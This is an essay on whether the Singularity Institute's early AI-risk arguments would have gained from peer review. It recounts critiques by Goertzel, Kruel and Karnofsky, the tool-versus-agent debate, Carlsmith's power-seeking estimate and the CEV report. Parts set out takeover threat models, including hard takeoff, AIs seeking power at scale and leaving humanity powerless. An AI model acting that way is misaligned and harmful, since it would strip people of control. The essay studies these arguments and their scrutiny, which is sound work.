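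When a Dutch medical journal showed its readers different versions of the same papers, they noticed an improvement after peer review and another after editing.

A larger and more recent comparison found modest gains. HealthDay (2025) reports that Christos Kotanidis and colleagues followed 496 clinical trial reports submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The journal published 156 and rejected 340, which appeared in 128 other journals. On average, the published abstract was better than the submitted one in 0.9 of the areas they assessed. An abstract is only a few hundred words long, so the main text may have changed more.

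None of these studies has a comparison group of papers that went through every step of publication except refereeing. Between submission and print, editors, statisticians and copy-editors work on a manuscript, and its authors have time to reconsider it. Fletcher and Fletcher conclude that editing "certainly" leads to better reports and that peer review "perhaps" does. They also cite systematic reviews that found limited and scattered evidence for the effect of refereeing itself.

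This weakens the commenter's case for journals somewhat, because the Singularity Institute could have hired a good editor without submitting anything to a journal. That editor might well have shortened the Sequences or asked for references in the CEV report. But authors can overrule an editor they employ, and papers at *Annals* improved most where authors tend to need outside pressure, such as in admitting limitations and toning down conclusions.

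### Why a noisy filter can still help

A review process that reverses half of its own acceptances can still be useful to readers, as a small example shows. Suppose authors submit 1,000 papers, of which 200 are strong and 800 are weak. A committee has a 70 per cent chance of accepting each strong paper and a 10 per cent chance of accepting each weak one. A second committee with the same probabilities then judges the same papers independently.

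| Papers | Strong | Weak | Share that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Accepted by the first committee | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| Accepted by both committees | 98 | 8 | 92% |

The first committee accepts 220 papers. The second accepts only 106 of these and rejects the other 52 per cent, which is almost exactly the NeurIPS result. Yet a reader with time for 50 papers would find about 32 strong ones on the accepted list and only ten in a random sample of submissions. Some of the reversals are strong papers that were unlucky the second time but were still worth reading.

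The invented probabilities fit the NeurIPS counts, but the counts do not prove them, because committees with a shared taste for fashionable topics could produce the same pattern. In that case, "strong" would mean only "fashionable". The first committee in the example also rejects 60 strong papers, which harms their authors.

LessWrong readers could already choose posts by their votes, their comments and what they thought of the author. A journal's verdict would have helped them only to the extent that it added information to these signals. It would have been more useful to the academics Muehlhauser wanted to reach, who did not know the authors or read the comments.

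### Arguments about future AI

The error rates from medicine are hard to apply to early AI risk research. Schroter and colleagues could count missed errors because doctors broadly agree on how to run a trial, and any expert shown the biased assignment of patients would call it a mistake. Philosophers don't agree on whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, so a referee who objects to that premise may have found an error or may simply disagree.

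Some faults in the institute's writing were ones that referees can check for. The CEV report, for example, neglected earlier philosophy, and some NeurIPS committees did catch earlier work that papers had overlooked. A referee can also notice a term that changes its meaning partway through, or a conclusion stronger than its premises. The *BMJ* figure is at least some reason to expect that one referee will miss many of these faults.

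Referees of an essay about Friendly AI would probably agree with each other no more often than referees did at NeurIPS, and perhaps less. Machine learning papers usually contain an experiment or a proof, yet individual opinion still accounted for half of the variation in NeurIPS scores. Opinion would matter more for an essay with less to check, so a single acceptance or rejection would be weak evidence of whether its thesis was true.

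The findings on how peer review improves papers are the most applicable to early AI risk research. Authors can state limitations, generalise carefully and moderate the tone of their conclusions without having data, and an argument about an untested future technology needs these things at least as much as a clinical trial does. The institute wouldn't have needed famous referees either. Fletcher and Fletcher cite two North American studies in which relatively junior academics wrote the best reviews, so finding referees in such a small field would have been a little easier.

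The experiments don't cover the choice the institute faced. Smith complained in 1997 that nobody had ever tested peer review against letting editors publish what they liked and relying on the correspondence columns to sort good work from bad. A blog with open comments is close to that alternative. The nearest evidence on it is discouraging about individual readers. An editorial summarised by the NHS mentions a study in which 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95 per cent of its 39 discrepancies (places where two statements could not both be true).

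A blog can make up for this by having many readers. If each reader had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular error, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one of fifty readers noticed it. In practice, readers tend to miss the same things, especially if they share the author's outlook, and someone who notices an error still has to take the trouble to point it out.

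## Whether the claims were tested without referees

The Singularity Institute's readers did criticise its argument in public, and three of them wrote at length between 2010 and 2012. Ben Goertzel was an AI researcher with his own project, Alexander Kruel was a regular on LessWrong, and Holden Karnofsky evaluated charities. They wanted different things from the institute, but all three first had to work out its argument for themselves because they could not find a text that set it out in full.

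### Goertzel's reconstruction

Goertzel had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*, and in 2008 the institute helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. For a time he held the title of Director of Research, and he was still an adviser in October 2010, when he wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The essay also appeared on the website of IEET, a futurist think tank. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for this claim. He asked readers to send him one if it existed.

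In the meantime he put one together himself from conversations and the institute's online material. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for the real ones.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it. (A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, through self-improvement.)
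4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible and disputed the other three. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after some AGI had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be gradual. He had no strong view about what would follow a hard takeoff and thought people would learn more from experiments with early systems. He complained that the institute's supporters had shown only that something frightening could happen, which is much easier than showing that it is likely.

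He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. If he was right, requiring a proof before building AGI would be a permanent ban. He preferred to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Someone who believed in an early hard takeoff would want to avoid building such systems, so most of the practical disagreement depended on the third premise.

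Goertzel had an obvious interest in the outcome, since the Scary Idea implied that he should stop his work. Commenters on his blog had told him so, and one had compared going ahead with AGI to committing the Holocaust. His interest is a reason to treat his confidence about gradual progress with some caution, but it does not affect his complaint that the argument was missing, because the institute could have refuted that complaint by linking to the argument.

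### Kruel's request for numbers

In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Alexander Kruel (2010) turned Goertzel's complaint into a specification. He wanted the institute to state, concisely and mathematically, how it had decided to make Friendly AI its top priority, with the probabilities it had used and the reasoning behind each. He also wanted it to compare AI with other threats to humanity, account for the harm that slower AI research might do, and explain why most scientists working on AI disagreed. His models were Robin Hanson's estimate for the simulation argument, which concerns the chance that people live in a computer simulation, and a case for deflecting asteroids by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok.

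One commenter told Kruel that he would be disappointed because nobody had any data. The commenter said the institute could break the question into parts and guess at each, but the guesses would be good only to an order of magnitude and would give people who had already made up their minds something to attack. Kruel evidently replied that he wanted a formula with variables, so that readers could put in their own values and see what followed, and that he was not asking for probabilities that "would withstand academic peer review".

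Kruel's answer is the better one. A lack of data is a reason to give a wide range rather than no number. As he had pointed out, the institute was already telling people that disaster was highly likely. That phrase rests on the same guesses as a figure but is harder to dispute. Goertzel joined the discussion and said he strongly suspected that the range for the conclusion would be too broad for anyone to say confidently whether AGI without a proof of safety would end badly.

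### Karnofsky's demand for outside tests

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on the blog of his organisation, GiveWell (2010), that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, he told them he could not tell whether they had the right team. He looked for achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications and commercially viable innovations. He did not believe the institute's mission required any of these, but he thought people with rare insight ought to be able to produce some, and that trying would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions. The institute's existing publications were in philosophy, which he thought "of questionable relevance", so a run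 of papers in *Minds and Machines*, like the one Muehlhauser proposed the next month, would have done little to satisfy him.

Karnofsky made the same complaint in May 2012, in the discussion of "feedback loops" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. A business that sells a bad product learns this by losing customers, whereas a charity can fail for years without knowing it. He suggested that the institute could create such tests by winning impressive endorsements or by developing harmless inventions that outsiders would recognise as good. Its published goals did not provide such tests because they were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, and he gave "publish more papers" as an example of a vague goal.

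Karnofsky wanted named people to endorse the institute's specific views on the record. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky gathered from Kurzweil's talks that Kurzweil saw safety as a matter of transparency and strong institutions, which differs from the institute's view. Karnofsky also raised matters that no referee would see, such as the theft of $118,803 in a year when the institute's budget was about $541,000.

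Three of Karnofsky's objections concerned the argument itself. In the first, he supposed that the institute had designed an AGI and written a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent. A journal would use two or three referees, so peer review could never have met this objection. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without experiments along the way, however many people have read them. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where specialists have published security proofs and later found that the proofs were wrong or used the wrong definition of security.

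Another objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky said both kinds of program first calculate the action that best serves some purpose. A tool then reports the result to its user, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route but does not drive the car. He thought an AGI that worked as a tool would be far safer and could help people design a safe agent later.

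A charity evaluator followed up the institute's references to find out why it expected AIs to be agents. By his account, he had already had many discussions with its supporters, and no one had given him a convincing answer. The paper people recommended as the clearest statement of the institute's case, by Muehlhauser and Salamon, dismissed question-answering AI by citing another paper, which assumed that such an AI would be an agent locked in a box. A third paper, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, made having goals part of its definition of AI. Referees routinely check whether a cited work supports the claim, but here the charity evaluator did it.

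His last objection was that the institute's scenario needed too many specific things to happen. Specialised programs might transform the world before anyone built an AGI, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same task. He saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out irrelevant or meaningless. He admitted that he had no tight case for any of this, partly because he found the institute's arguments too vague to rebut.

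### The institute's answers

Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique. He told Karnofsky that each complaint was either correct, or incorrect but unanswered "in clear argumentative writing". He said the complaint about tools was of the second kind. When the critique appeared, he posted a list of recent improvements, including that more peer-reviewed publications were due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined.

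In July, Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) went through the critique point by point. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, citing the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to describe Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, filled the gaps in Yudkowsky's reasoning with his own best guesses, and still ended up with very little. Muehlhauser explained that the institute lacked the money and people to write up hundreds of arguments. He also conceded the shortage of endorsements and said that, to his knowledge, the institute had not tried very hard to get them. But he pointed out that the leading AI textbook spent several pages on AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro, while leaving out the much larger academic field of machine ethics.

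Muehlhauser conceded less about feedback loops. He said that commercial products would distract the staff from their main work, and that a forecast about the next thirty years cannot produce quick results to learn from. Jaan Tallinn had gone further the year before, in the edited record of a conversation with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He compared the institute to someone looking for a cure for a terminal disease, and thought it made no sense to insist that the cure also be useful for something else. Tallinn had a point about products, but Muehlhauser also mentioned that Bostrom's institute at Oxford did similar long-range work and had many refereed papers and some major awards. An organisation that forecasts the distant future can evidently get outsiders to judge its work, even if they cannot confirm its forecasts.

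Yudkowsky had already answered the objection about tools in a separate post, which Muehlhauser summarised. Tool designers would face many of the same problems as agent designers, such as getting the program to identify its user correctly within its model of the world, so they would need the same experts. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this in his critique, replying that a team reckless enough to build an agent would not apply a theory of Friendliness either.

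Yudkowsky also thought it unfair to blame the institute for not having dealt with tools earlier. Nearly everyone who heard about the problem saw a different obvious solution. Kurzweil's, for example, was to merge humans with machines. Yudkowsky was right, because no author can answer every objection in advance. Referees help with this by telling an author which objections a specialist finds most pressing.

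Muehlhauser's own summary of the case was the most revealing part of his reply. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, and that people should do research now to improve the chances that they will. He stressed that this argument does not depend on a hard takeoff, although he could see why many people thought it did, given the institute's name, Yudkowsky's writing and its current research summary. He took his summary of the case from an outline for a paper that he, Christiano, Shulman and Beckstead had not had the resources to write.

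So Goertzel had spent much of his essay on a premise that, by 2012, the institute's director did not consider necessary. No agreed version of the argument existed, so Goertzel had not misread it. A journal would be very unlikely to publish a paper that didn't state what it claims, and if an editor had asked for such a statement in 2005, both sides might have avoided several years of arguing about the wrong thing.

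### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which made AI risk one of its priorities. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained that in 2012 he had assumed any topic so important must have a community of experts. Since no such experts endorsed the institute, he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

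Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues mostly took no interest in the subject, or avoided it for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss it. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though "more clearly and carefully stated". He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky heard that many of the book's points were new to people in the field. None of the critics he read relied on the distinction between tools and agents. He concluded that no academic field could claim to be the home of expertise on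 AI risk.

Karnofsky's change of mind helps the institute, because it means the missing endorsements were much weaker evidence against it than he had supposed. But it also shows what the institute lost by not submitting papers. For about five years, an intelligent and sympathetic outsider treated experts' silence as a judgment against it. If an editor had sent a paper out for review, a few specialists would have had to read the argument and write down what was wrong with it. If they had produced no strong counterargument, Karnofsky would have had a reason to reconsider well before 2014. Editors might have rejected the first few papers unread, but the institute had time to keep trying.

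Karnofsky also softened his view of feedback loops. When he read history, he was surprised by how much Bell Labs and other research laboratories had achieved with little competition or accountability, and by how often thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had reached sound conclusions mainly by reasoning. He still thought it unwise to act on an idea just because it seems logical and has no obvious flaws, and wanted people to investigate such arguments thoroughly first. In September 2016, Open Philanthropy published a summary describing the shift as fairly dramatic. The episode is good evidence that a carefully written book can win over a sceptic, but not that the book's predictions are right, since Karnofsky was responding largely to how others had received it.

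### Secrecy as a reason not to publish

Karnofsky was sceptical when the staff told him in 2011 that publishing general knowledge about building AGI could be dangerous. He thought a team with real insight could publish or sell inventions in harmless areas, such as speech recognition and language translation. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing it.

With hindsight, translation was an unlucky example. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models, in a paper that tested it mainly on translation. The staff were therefore right that progress in a narrow application can speed up AI in general. But nothing suggests that the institute had such an invention to hide in 2011.

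In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that new results would stay inside the organisation unless staff specifically decided to release them. He worried that some of the work might help people build more powerful AI, and he wanted researchers to be able to think without considering at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

Keeping research secret removes the check on which the case for blogging relies, because readers cannot find mistakes in work they never see. Only colleagues chosen by MIRI can then find them. MIRI could instead show secret work to a few outside specialists who agreed not to pass it on, since referees already read manuscripts in confidence.

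The worry also applies to only part of what the institute wrote. Publishing an algorithm may be dangerous, but the institute wanted as many people as possible to hear the argument that AI is dangerous, so secrecy cannot explain why Goertzel had to put that argument together himself.

### Readers who acted as reviewers

Tallinn's unsuccessful search for a rebuttal was a rather weak test, though the staff offered it as a sign of outside validation. The story comes from the institute and leaves out whom he asked and whether they had read anything beforehand. Someone who hears an unfamiliar argument in conversation may not think of a good reply until a week later.

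Tallinn's exchange with Karnofsky was a much better test. They spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei found the idea of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought it might not apply to whatever actually happened. Two days later, Karnofsky emailed Tallinn to describe a program that would predict far better than people but would only report its predictions. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered".

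The next day, Tallinn sent an answer with three cases. If the program could not predict the effects of changes to its own code, it would not be powerful enough for this to count as a takeoff. If it could, and made the changes, the result would be an ordinary hard takeoff. If it could but did not make them, people would still be in danger, because someone might connect it to a simple second program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried that action out. Karnofsky questioned part of the last case, and Tallinn agreed that his wording had been ambiguous and rewrote it.

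All this took less than a week. A journal would have needed months to get as far, and its referees might never have thought of the objection, which became a central part of Karnofsky's critique a year later. The exchange is probably the best example of informal review from the period, but it depended on unusual people. Karnofsky had a professional reason to pursue the objection, since donors kept asking him about the institute, and Tallinn was willing to admit in writing that he had missed something. Tallinn also said on the call that he had only limited knowledge of the institute's research, so he was not answering on behalf of its authors.

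Comment threads could also test claims, on a smaller scale. Under *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, one commenter argued that starting an AGI with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone was morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people, assuming a world population of 6.5 billion. Another replied that this left out the possible benefit, and that if the same AGI had a 0.2 per cent chance of saving everyone, refusing to start it would be worse by the same reasoning. A third pointed out that neither calculation settled the matter if people could first work on improving the odds.

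The same thread also shows how casually readers could treat facts. Goertzel and Kruel had both listed Bostrom among the people who rejected the institute's view. A reader who knew most of Bostrom's papers could not recall any such disagreement and asked for a reference. Someone answered from memory that Bostrom had put the chance of AGI by 2100 near 50 per cent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it arrived at about 20 per cent. Together these imply a risk of roughly 10 per cent, which is lower than the institute's estimate but hardly dismissive. Nobody in that exchange supplied a source or was required to.

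Karnofsky did not rely on comments to change his mind, because anyone can write one in a few minutes and he expected more than he could read. He promised instead to consider an official response of up to 50,000 words if the institute's executive director or a majority of its board approved it. In effect, he asked the institute to act as an editor, which gave it a reason to choose its best arguments and let him know which replies it was prepared to defend. He had also shown drafts of his critique to nine named people, including Amodei and Beckstead, and to Muehlhauser, which is probably more review than most LessWrong posts receive before publication.

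The institute answered him in two long posts. LessWrong readers have since given the critique 323 points, Muehlhauser's general reply 71 and Yudkowsky's post on tools 152, so the community did not simply reward its own side. But there was no one to decide whether the answers were adequate or to require changes to the original texts. The two sides continued the discussion in private meetings and wrote up some of them. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists meetings between Karnofsky and MIRI in 2013 and 2014.

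Public dialogues still have this gap. In 2021, Yudkowsky held a long series of written discussions with other researchers, which MIRI published. In the closing thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, one participant said of an earlier exchange that Yudkowsky seemed to have been describing what he actually expected, while the AI researcher Richard Ngo seemed to have been choosing optimistic replies to balance Yudkowsky's pessimism. Yudkowsky's response moved to another subject, whereas an editor would have sent the question back to be answered.

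### Organised review after publication

Since then, people in the field have made several attempts to organise review. LessWrong has held an annual review since December 2019, in which members nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them and vote on which have held up best. The delay gives this review an advantage over journals, whose referees must judge a paper before anyone has tried to use it.

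In 2021 a few researchers led by Adam Shimi ran a trial on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and is the current name for much of what the institute called Friendly AI.) They asked readers to suggest posts and published long signed reviews of a few. The reviews took a lot of time, and the trial did not become a regular service.

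The Unjournal, a newer organisation, pays experts to evaluate working papers and publishes their reports and ratings, but does not accept or reject papers. Its evaluations can reach people who read only forums. For example, the Effective Altruism Forum post *summary against the singularity hypothesis* has an automated note that The Unjournal has rated one of the papers it mentions, on AI and economic growth. The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, have started refereed proceedings, which are closer to ordinary peer review.

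| Form of review | Who reviews | Independence from the author | Must the author answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment threads | Anyone who reads the post | Low, since most are the author's regular readers | No |
| Karnofsky's critique | A charity evaluator, with help from readers of his draft | High | No, but donors were watching |
| Annual LessWrong review | Members of the site | Fairly low | No |
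| Alignment Forum trial | A few researchers in the same field | Moderate | No |
| The Unjournal | Paid experts | High | No, but authors may publish a reply |
| ILIAD proceedings | Referees whom the editors choose | Moderate, in a small field | Yes, to have the paper accepted |

Only the proceedings can require an author to answer criticism before a paper is accepted. This advantage may be small, because an author who ignores a good public criticism looks bad to everyone who has read it. But those readers have to include people whose opinion the author cares about, and in 2010 the institute could ignore Kruel with few consequences. Independent reviewers are harder to get. The annual review draws on people LessWrong attracted, so any tendency of the site to attract people who already agree also affects who does the reviewing.

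There is some evidence that these informal checks had left a lot undone. In a 2020 interview, Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel said he would want the arguments "much more sussed out" before urging people to leave other good work for AI. He was a researcher at Bostrom's institute and supported more work on AI safety. By then, these arguments had helped move millions of dollars and many careers.

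### Arguments and forecasts

A referee can check whether an argument's conclusion follows, whether the citations support it, and whether the author has left out an option, as the commenters on Kruel's post did at first. A referee in 2012 could have told Muehlhauser and Salamon that they had assumed an AGI would be an agent, but nobody could have checked then whether AGIs would in fact be agents. Karnofsky's view on this shifted partly because of later research. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's 2016 document that the rise of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had persuaded him that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool.

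Kruel's request shows how the two kinds of checking fit together, although it took more than ten years for someone to meet it in full. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the world well enough to seek power | 65% |
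| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways on a large scale | 65% |
| This leaves humanity permanently without power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 per cent. A reader who thinks the fifth step is twice as likely can change its probability to 80 per cent and get about 10 per cent. The steps do not require a hard takeoff, so people who expect gradual progress, as Goertzel does, can also accept the argument.

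Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked several people to review the report and published their reviews. Some criticised the way he had divided the argument. The reviewers also gave their own probabilities, which ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Careful reading by well-informed people revealed the disagreement but didn't reduce it much. More referees would probably not have helped, because the reviewers disagreed about what will happen rather than about what Carlsmith had written.

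The critics of 2010 to 2012 had no feedback loop to test their claims with either. Goertzel's expectation of gradual progress was a forecast, and so was Karnofsky's estimate of a more than 90 per cent chance that the idea of Friendliness would turn out not to matter.

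## Why outsiders found the work hard to read and trust

Goertzel, Kruel and Karnofsky were patient readers, and even Goertzel could find no clear written argument. Most outsiders had less reason to persist. An academic who opened one of the Singularity Institute's texts found unfamiliar terms for familiar ideas and links to posts explaining the terms, but had no referee's assurance that the links were worth following.

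### Translating the CEV report

In March 2011 Muehlhauser used the CEV report to show how the institute would have to write for a journal. He said he was not criticizing the report, since Yudkowsky had not written it for a journal. He asked readers to imagine that it was 2004 and that he and Yudkowsky were writing the report together.

The co-authors would first have had to explain that the paper was about how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically. The subject had no settled name. Muehlhauser listed "artificial morality" from 1992, "computational ethics" from 2000 and Yudkowsky's own "friendly AI" from 2001. The co-authors would have cited the earlier work and explained what they meant before choosing a term.

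The next problem was the word "volition". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explained it with a story about Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred decides on box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose that box if he knew the facts. Philosophers already called this an informed desire, meaning what someone would want if fully informed. They had worked out several precise versions, and a journal would have expected authors to pick one and cite the people who used it.

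Muehlhauser translated most of the report's other special terms in the same way.

| Term | What Yudkowsky meant | Muehlhauser's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Volition | What a person would want if they knew more | Informed desire |
| Spread | How far that is random, unpredictable or too hard to compute | Uncertainty |
| Muddle | Self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only while they do not have one | Inconsistency or incoherence |
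| Extrapolation | Working out what a person would want under better conditions | Two ideas that philosophers keep apart |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now | None given |

Yudkowsky's terms can often be translated into ordinary words without losing meaning. He wrote that "spread" and "muddle" both add to "chaos", and that a young Friendly AI should not guess when there is too much of it. In ordinary words, if people's informed desires are too inconsistent or too uncertain to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down. "Distance" is easier to justify as a new term. Yudkowsky used it to limit what the AI may do in people's name, and a journal might well have accepted it if he had explained why no existing word would do.

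The word "extrapolation" was the most serious problem. In the story of the boxes, Fred wants a diamond throughout and is only wrong about how to get it. Philosophers would say that new information changes his means but not his end. But Yudkowsky also applied the word to changes in what people ultimately want, such as those that might occur if they had "grown up farther together". In one of his cases, Fred hates Steve and plans to murder him. Yudkowsky imagined that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, and concluded that the murder was not part of Fred's volition.

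Philosophers distinguish the two ideas because they need different justifications. Telling Fred where the diamond is helps him get what he already wants, but anyone who acts on what a changed Fred would want has to explain why the changed Fred should overrule the real one. Yudkowsky addressed this in a sentence, suggesting that people who routinely modified themselves would see regret after such a change as much like regret at opening the wrong box. A referee would probably have asked him to defend that claim at length.

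Muehlhauser said that mixing the two ideas without explanation would definitely have kept the paper out of mainstream journals. He said Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful but had left it out because the report did not go into enough detail about building such a system. Another LessWrong contributor doubted that the distinction mattered as much for a proposal this ambitious as it does for ordinary human decisions. None of this discussion appeared in the report itself.

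### What the missing references cost

The report cites nobody, so readers could not learn from it that philosophers had spent decades attacking theories of this kind. Sobel, whose paper Yudkowsky gave up on, has argued that no single adviser could be fully informed in the way such theories require. The adviser would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside, but some experiences change people so much that they can no longer appreciate other experiences. Sobel also suggested that an adviser who knew vastly more might find an ordinary life so limited that they would wish their ordinary self dead. Without references, Wei Dai had to rediscover some of the standard objections.

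Philosophers may also have missed the report's possible answer to Sobel's second worry. Yudkowsky imagined that people's unrecognisably advanced future selves might place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thought this would be a poor reason for an AI to encourage people to eat cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying it. As future selves grow more distant from present ones, their wishes for the AI to do something should lose force much faster than their wishes for it to prevent something. On this rule, an incomprehensible wish for someone's death would count for very little. Yudkowsky did not mention Sobel's objection, so a philosopher could easily miss that the passage might answer it.

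References would also have strengthened Yudkowsky's case. Muehlhauser thought neuroscience overwhelmingly confirmed Yudkowsky's claims about the complexity of human wishes, and he pointed to a recent Oxford University Press volume on pleasure and desire. Journal reviewers would have expected such evidence, but the institute's writers often appealed to their readers' intuitions.

The best evidence that the vocabulary put readers off comes from Muehlhauser himself. He admired Yudkowsky's work, but said he had tried to read the CEV report a few times and got so confused, partly by the double meaning of "extrapolation", that he stopped before he fully understood it. An academic with no prior interest would probably have stopped sooner.

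A reader who understood the report could not be sure that Yudkowsky still believed it. He wrote that it should stay current until late June 2004, "when I plan to have an unexpected insight", and then added that the insight had taken two days. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately. He also said that the essay confused CEV as a starting procedure for an AI with CEV as a description of a nice place to live.

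The idea itself is fairly easy to state. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a later explanatory website, describes an AI that would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it did, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would act only to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things.

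### Following the links

Readers who got past the vocabulary still had to work through dozens of linked posts. Academic papers also refer to other texts, but a reader can usually follow the argument without opening them. In the Sequences, a link often led to a definition or a step in the argument, so a reader who skipped it could miss something essential. Readers also couldn't easily tell in advance how many posts a conclusion depended on. A supporter could always tell a critic to read another post, and the critic had no easy way to check whether it would help.

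Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length, mostly in late 2008 on the blog they shared, whether a single AI project could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected many competing projects to advance together, with growth spread across the economy.

In 2012 Muehlhauser told Vance that readers of this debate found five ways to interpret every other paragraph, had no references to check, and ended up with "no idea what to think". He was exaggerating, but Hallquist had also struggled to reconstruct Yudkowsky's side. The two debaters knew each other's views well and replied within days, so the exchange worked better for them than for later readers.

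Hanson complained about unfamiliar concepts during the debate. He thought inventing new abstractions was far too easy, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to something as remote as advanced AI. As an economist, he preferred ideas that other researchers had already used and criticised. Even a reader who had blogged alongside Yudkowsky for two years had trouble with the vocabulary. Translating it into familiar terms might not have been enough, because Hanson doubted whether the new concepts referred to anything real.

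### Review as a reason to start reading

Outsiders had to decide whether to read these texts before knowing how difficult they were. Some academics decided by checking whether a journal had accepted the work. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a commenter paraphrased a speaker at a sceptics' conference who saw no reason to treat unreviewed writing differently from "the ramblings of the Time Cube guy". Time Cube was a notorious website whose author claimed that four days occur simultaneously in each rotation of the Earth.

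The rule is much too harsh as a judgement of what is true. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who reads only published work takes on the biases of journals, which tend to favour positive results. The rule makes more sense as a way to decide what to read first. A well-known physicist cannot check every new theory that strangers send, and loses little by starting with the ones a journal has accepted.

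Vance doubted that the lack of peer review kept these readers away. She thought most people who gave that reason would not have taken the institute seriously anyway, and that academic prestige came mainly from belonging to an elite university. Muehlhauser answered that he cared about particular people who would not check an author's affiliation but would notice clear writing and references to related work. He compared *Creating Friendly AI* with "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a later scholarly piece he co-wrote. Neither had an author from an elite university, but he thought the later one looked "much less crankish".

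His comparison does not show how much review itself mattered, because the two texts also differ in style, length and references. If a busy reader reacted mainly to those differences, the institute could have persuaded that reader with a careful preprint. Vance asked for examples of people who had paid attention only because a work was peer-reviewed, and Muehlhauser was not yet free to name any.

Some academics did read the unreviewed texts. One commenter on Muehlhauser's April post had just finished reading a dissertation by a philosophy student at Rutgers, whose department ranked second in the world in a standard list. The dissertation's introduction named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and *Creating Friendly AI* as inspirations, and discussed the last at greatest length. The commenter also mentioned papers that cited Yudkowsky's online introduction to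 Bayesian reasoning, but still wanted the institute to publish in mainstream venues.

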